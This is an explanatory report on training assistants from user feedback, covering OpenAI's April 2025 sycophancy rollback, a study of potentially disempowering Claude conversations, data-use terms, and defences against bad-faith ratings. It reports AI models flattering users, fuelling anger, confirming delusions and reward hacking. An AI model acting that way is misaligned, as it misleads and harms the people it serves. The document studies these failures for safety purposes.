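OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a small increase in the weight given to user feedback can make a model flatter users instead of being honest, as in the earlier arithmetic. But OpenAI calls it an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights or describes a version trained with all the other changes but without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

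The updated model did more than pay compliments. According to OpenAI, it endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company had several chances to catch this before release:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reason found to stop the release |
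| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, choices between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The user trial couldn't fill this gap because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the company had added to the training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them. The result was therefore good evidence that users liked the answers, but not that the answers benefited them.

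The testers who had doubts were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to act on their impressions despite positive results from all the other tests. It released the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

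The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had probably contributed to the fault, but it also helped staff recognize the fault after the release.

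In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, to adjust training and the system prompt against sycophancy, and to let users choose among several personalities. In its second, it announced changes to how it approves releases. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release even when user trials look good, and the release tests include checks for sycophancy. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even small updates.

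The changes to approval address the failure more directly than the promise about long-term satisfaction, because people can stay satisfied for a long time with a model that misleads them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants said they were more likely to return to the model that took their side. OpenAI described user ratings as often useful and didn't say it would stop training on them.

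### What Claude's users rated highly

Anthropic has since examined whether users of its assistant, Claude, give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Because researchers can seldom tell from a log what someone truly values, they looked mainly for conversations with the potential to disempower, such as those where the model confirmed a delusion, told a user which person was morally right, or wrote the messages that a user sent to a partner.

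Language models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of mild would count as close to a human's moderate.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also found that some users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

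Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment: distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The finding is the best evidence so far that the preference for flattery seen in experiments also affects ratings in a real product.

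The finding is a correlation among people who chose to leave a rating. Someone discussing a painful breakup may press thumbs-up more readily than someone fixing a spreadsheet, regardless of the response. Sharma and colleagues note that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Most of the conversations contained only a potential for harm, and some of the users who approved may have been right.

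As in the therapy simulation, a random audit would probably miss the worst cases. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 200 conversations would have an 86% chance of containing none. An auditor would have to sample from subjects such as relationships and health, or use a classifier to select conversations for review.

Replacing users' ratings with a reward model isn't a complete solution either. Sharma and colleagues used artificial requests to test one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower users. The researchers say that developers now often train on examples generated from written principles too, but that human feedback still plays a central role. They trace the weakness to preference data, most of which records what people want in the short term. This problem would affect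 paid annotators' judgments as well as users'.

### Why some signals held up better

| Product | Signal | What users knew when they reacted | What else shaped the reward or the model | What could reveal a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | Continuing to chat, keeping a reply | Whether they enjoyed the chat | Earlier training on novels | Number of returning users |
| Meta AI | Hearts | Whether the reply pleased them | Helpfulness and safety rewards from annotators | Helpfulness scores, safety tests, reading the replies |
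| Cursor Tab | Accepted suggestions | Whether the edit looked like what they wanted | Earlier training | None reported |
| Cursor Composer | Edits that stay, dissatisfied messages | Often, whether the code worked | Simulated coding tasks | Tests before each release, monitoring of behaviour |
| Airbnb | Choices, adopted drafts, written reasons | Company policy and the customer's case | Earlier annotation | Human reviewers and an LLM judge |
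| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Whether the answer pleased them | A main reward signal that the update weakened | Testers' impressions, then public use |

Signals worked best when the user faced the consequences. An Airbnb employee who adopts a bad draft has to deal with the customer, and a programmer who keeps bad code will probably have to fix it. A user who gives a heart or thumbs-up loses nothing if the answer later proves wrong. Signals tied to real outcomes were more informative, but they didn't prevent reward hacking at Cursor, because the rewards left out broken tool calls and unnecessary questions.

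Only Meta varied the weight on user feedback while keeping the other rewards fixed, so its results are the clearest evidence on how much weight user feedback should get. The weights don't carry over directly to other products. Even at Meta, a reward's weight wasn't simply its share of influence on training, because each reward applied to its own set of requests.

How long a fault lasted depended most on independent checks. Meta had a helpfulness score based on annotators' judgments, and Cursor had its count of edits. OpenAI had only its testers' doubts and gave more weight to the user trial.

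The subject matter may explain part of the pattern. Questions about code and customer support often have right answers, while a conversation about a breakup may not, so even a carefully chosen signal might have worked less well for ChatGPT. Six cases that companies chose to publish aren't enough evidence to separate this explanation from the others.

Of the companies in this section, only Chai based its reward entirely on user reactions, and its product was entertainment. Airbnb came closest to replacing a separate annotation process, but it relied on knowledgeable staff, whom it asked to annotate during their normal work. A company that sells a drafting assistant to law firms could similarly learn from the corrections lawyers make to clauses before sending them out, if the firms and their clients allowed it.

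## Who the users are, and whose conversations can be used

A company that sells software to law firms knows that its users are lawyers. The developer of a general assistant has far more users but seldom knows what they do for a living. The law and its own terms of service also restrict which conversations it can train on.

### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had language models classify about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. They left out business, enterprise and education plans, users who had opted out of training, and people who gave their age as under 18. The sample is therefore close to the pool of conversations OpenAI can train on.

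In June 2025, 27% of messages were about paid work, down from 47% a year earlier. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, because total use grew almost sixfold. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the work share kept falling until December 2025.

Writing requests made up about a quarter of all ChatGPT messages by mid-2025. In two-thirds of them, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, and users can usually judge the result. Tutoring and teaching, which learners can't easily check, made up another 10.2% of messages.

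Specialist tasks were less common. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation for 3% and data analysis for 0.4%. Technical help as a whole fell from 12% of use to about 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues think programmers may have moved to code editors and coding agents. If so, much of the feedback on code now comes from tools like Cursor rather than from ChatGPT.

Claude's users do more technical work. Anthropic (2026) estimates in its June 2026 Economic Index report that computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude usage, compared with 4% of American jobs. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Personal use of Claude has grown too, from 35% to 42%, according to PPC Land's summary of an earlier report in the series. PPC Land also says that the average wage in the occupations associated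 with people's requests fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90 between January 2025 and February 2026. That is still well above the American average of $37.30.

### How many of the users are experts

A request about contract law may come from a lawyer or from someone who can't afford one, so the topic of a request doesn't reliably show the user's occupation. Anthropic ran into this problem when it compared its logs with a survey of about 9,700 users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers were evidently using Claude for other things.

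Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT accounts with public employment information and found an occupation for about 40,000 users. The share of messages about work was 57% in computing, 50% in management and business, 48% in engineering and science, 44% in a group that included law, education and health care, and 40% among workers outside the professions. These figures are all well above 27%, partly because the data go back to May 2024, and perhaps partly because people with public employment records aren't typical users. Lawyers were scarce in this sample. The researchers reported a type of work only if at least 100 people in an occupation had asked for it, and for legal occupations only documenting information reached that number.

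*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a later OpenAI study, examined more than 800,000 work messages from Americans in eight occupations, including law, finance, engineering and marketing. It classified 61.5% as generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% as work typical of the sender's own occupation and 16.8% as work typical of another. Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% fell outside the sender's occupation. That share was 56% for legal workers and 77% for customer-experience staff.

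If 27% of messages are about work and 21.8% of those belong to the sender's own occupation, then roughly 6% of all messages are specialist use, or about 156 million a day at the volume of June 2025. This estimate is probably too high, because the people in the sample worked for organizations that had bought ChatGPT Business, but even a tenth of it would be 16 million messages a day. Most of these messages are requests rather than judgments, and belonging to an occupation doesn't make someone good at it. Still, OpenAI's logs must contain a great many reactions from people who know the subject.

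Finding those reactions is harder, because a developer needs to know both who the user is and whether the request is in the user's field. A lawyer, for example, judges a marketing plan as a layperson. OpenAI couldn't link individual conversations to jobs in its 2025 study, because an outside partner held the employment data and released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

A developer could ask users about their profession, or guess from how they write. Anthropic estimates how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt. For prompts that led to academic papers, the average was more than 16 years, and 15% required 20 years or more. But a student who pastes in a professor's article would look like a professor by this measure.

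### What the terms allow

The table summarizes the terms that four companies had published by late 2025. Each company has separate terms for individuals and for organizations. Companies revise these terms often, and some details differ by country.

| Company | Individual accounts | How long it keeps conversations | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on conversations unless the user switches this off | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | No training by default |
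| Anthropic | Trains on conversations if the user leaves the setting on | Up to five years with the setting on, 30 days with it off | No training by default |
| Google (Gemini) | Trains on conversations while the activity setting is on, as it is by default for adults | 18 months by default, or up to three years for those that human reviewers have read | No training on Workspace customers' conversations without permission |
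| Meta | Trains on conversations with Meta AI. People in the European Union can object, but Americans have no general opt-out | No fixed period | No training on requests sent through its Llama service for developers |

Anthropic's policy changed the most in 2025. The company hadn't previously trained on consumers' chats by default, but in August it announced that it would begin to do so for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when they used its coding agent, Claude Code. Existing users had to choose by the autumn, through a pop-up with the switch for allowing training already set to "on". The change applied to new and resumed conversations, and the company extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who agreed.

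Clicking a feedback button can override some of these settings. According to OpenAI's help pages, the company could still train on a whole conversation if a user who had opted out of training rated an answer in it. Anthropic's terms made a similar exception for business customers who chose to send feedback. Few people who click the button will know that it can let the developer use a conversation it otherwise couldn't have used.

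In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept the chats indefinitely. They also found that the policies often left out important information about what the companies did with the data. Most people never change a default, so these settings give developers far more conversations than a request for consent would. As a result, many users whose reactions train a model never deliberately chose to help train it.

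### The missing professionals

If business accounts are closed to training by default, the pool of usable conversations should lack much of the professional use that would let user feedback replace expert annotation. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) fits this expectation. It covers only accounts that individuals manage and omits OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

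An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are lawyers, and 700 of them use an account their firm pays for. If 40% of the other 300 opt out of training, 180 lawyers remain. Suppose also that 10% of the other 999,000 users have business accounts and 5% of the rest opt out, which leaves 854,145. Lawyers then make up 0.02% of the available users instead of 0.1%, mostly because business accounts are excluded.

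The web designer from the earlier example is a freelancer who probably uses a personal account, so the developer can learn from her approval of the void clause. The contract lawyer probably uses her firm's account, so when she notices the missing exceptions and restores them, her correction stays out of the training data.

The pool of usable conversations still includes professional use. The people in Chin and Richmond's study had all stated their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, but the messages studied came from their individual accounts. Some work that employers might expect to find in a protected account is therefore done outside it. The 716 million daily work messages that Chatterji and colleagues estimated were also all on consumer plans. The pool probably lacks work on confidential documents. Firms have the strongest reasons to keep that work on a business account, and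 laboratories now pay former employees to advise on it.

### Rules on reuse

Even when a developer's terms allow training, data-protection law may limit it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. A company that collected data for one purpose, such as answering a question, can't freely reuse it for an incompatible one. Health data and some other sensitive categories have stricter rules. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a legitimate interest can justify developing an AI model, but only after a case-by-case assessment of whether the company needs the data and how the use affects people.

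People can also object to the use of their data or ask a company to erase it. A developer can delete a conversation from its logs and leave it out of future training, but removing the conversation's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder.

Conversations also often include information about other people. The designer may accept an assistant's terms for herself, but her client, whose name and fee appear in the chat, hasn't agreed to them. The people whose feedback would be most useful are often the least free to share it. Lawyers and doctors, for example, have duties of confidentiality that an app setting doesn't waive, and American health privacy law restricts what hospitals can give to outside companies.

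Privacy also makes expert audits harder, because an expert has to read the conversations. No one on Chatterji and colleagues' team read users' messages. To check their automated classifiers against human judgment, they had people label conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. A developer that wants a lawyer to examine a few hundred clauses must either get permission to show them to her or remove identifying details while keeping the facts the legal answer depends on.

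### Who reacts, and how to read them

Most users in the pool leave no rating. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one in 10,000 conversations from a year of ChatGPT use and found roughly 60,000 answers that had both a rating and a later message from the user. Scaled up to all conversations that year, this suggests about 600 million rated answers, or very roughly one for every thousand messages. Meta AI's users gave hearts at a similar rate.

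Thumbs-up made up 86% of the ratings, outnumbering thumbs-down about six to one. In the written feedback in the public LMSYS log, by contrast, an automated search found 15 complaints for every expression of praise. The products and years differ, but people may also press a button when they are pleased and type when they want something fixed. A developer who read only one kind of feedback would misjudge how satisfied users were, because of the selective response calculated earlier.

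The researchers also had GPT-5 judge from a user's next message whether the previous answer had satisfied her. When the user had given a thumbs-down, GPT-5 was about equally likely to call the interaction good or bad. Human raters did little better, and their agreement with one another was low (a kappa of 0.20). Two members of Liu's team reached a kappa of 0.70 when they marked which messages in public logs contained feedback. They had the whole conversation and shared guidelines, while OpenAI's raters saw the user's messages but not the assistant's answer. Recognizing that someone is asking for a change is also easier than telling how satisfied she is. Both differences favour training on specific corrections over training on guesses about the user's satisfaction.

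As people delegate more, they may write fewer reactions. Anthropic found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of messages, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A session with only one prompt has no follow-up message to learn from, so the developer would need to see whether the user published or rewrote the text. Chats still give more opportunities for feedback when the work is valuable, since conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third.

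### Feedback in bad faith

Some people try to teach a model the wrong thing, and experiments have shown that a small number of votes can steer a model trained on them. A developer can filter out toxic or inconsistent messages one at a time, but a single misleading rating may look like an honest mistake. Deliberate manipulation is easier to recognize from a pattern across many ratings.

Meta's researchers tested this idea on their public chatbots. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju and colleagues compared methods for detecting bad examples with methods for detecting bad users, whom they called trolls. Detecting bad users worked best, because someone who gives hostile feedback once tends to do it again. The team then used such techniques to train BlenderBot 3x on conversations and feedback that people had agreed to share. In *Improving Open Language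 Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu and colleagues report that people preferred BlenderBot 3x to its predecessor and that it gave safer replies in difficult conversations.

This defence works against people who generally behave badly. It offers less protection against a coordinated group whose other feedback is normal, and none against sincere users who reward flattery.

A developer can also give reliable users more weight. If users make independent mistakes when choosing between two answers, and user *i* is right with probability *p*, the best weight for her vote is

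$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A lawyer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and an ordinary user who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the lawyer would count for about as much as five ordinary users. Someone who guesses at random gets zero. Someone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the answer she rejected.

To use the formula, the developer must estimate each person's accuracy, for example by comparing their ratings with answers that experts have checked. Twenty such comparisons would give only a crude estimate, and at one rating per thousand answers, the average user would have to receive 20,000 answers to provide twenty ratings. Weighting each individual's ratings is therefore practical mainly for people who rate often, who may be unusual in other ways. For everyone else, the developer could estimate reliability by group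 and subject, such as programmers rating code.

### Who can collect feedback

OpenAI says that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. A start-up with 10,000 users who each hold two conversations a week would need almost a year to collect a million conversations, the number that yielded 840 preference pairs about contracts in the earlier cost estimate. By then its model would probably have changed. A laboratory without users can buy expert annotation, but it can't buy a billion people's reactions to its own model. If user feedback replaced expert annotation, companies with popular assistants would gain a further advantage.

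University researchers have the same difficulty. WildChat's creators had to pay for other people's use of OpenAI's models to get the logs. Liu and colleagues call the difficulty of gathering user data an obstacle to their kind of research.

*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya et al., 2025) objects that the leading laboratories collect most feedback and keep it private. Drawing on open-source software, citizen science and other projects that depend on volunteers, it recommends building a public pool of feedback around specialized models. People who use a model for a particular purpose would correct it, and the resulting improvements would give them a reason to continue. Their feedback would also go into a general pool that anyone could use to train models.

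Earlier projects show that volunteers will take part. More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant, an open dataset published in 2023 that contains about 161,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings. ShareLM, a browser extension from Don-Yehiya's group, lets people donate their conversations with existing chatbots. But OpenAssistant's volunteers were annotating for a cause, so their participation is little evidence of whether people will share their real work.

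Specialized models could help with the shortage of experts, because the users of a model for contract lawyers would mostly be contract lawyers. A professional association might run one for its members and set rules for removing clients' details before conversations entered the pool. The association would also know its members' field, whereas the developer of a general assistant has to guess its users' fields. But an open pool needs its own defences, since anyone who wants to mislead the models trained on it can contribute to it and study its contents. It also needs a steady supply of new conversations as models improve.
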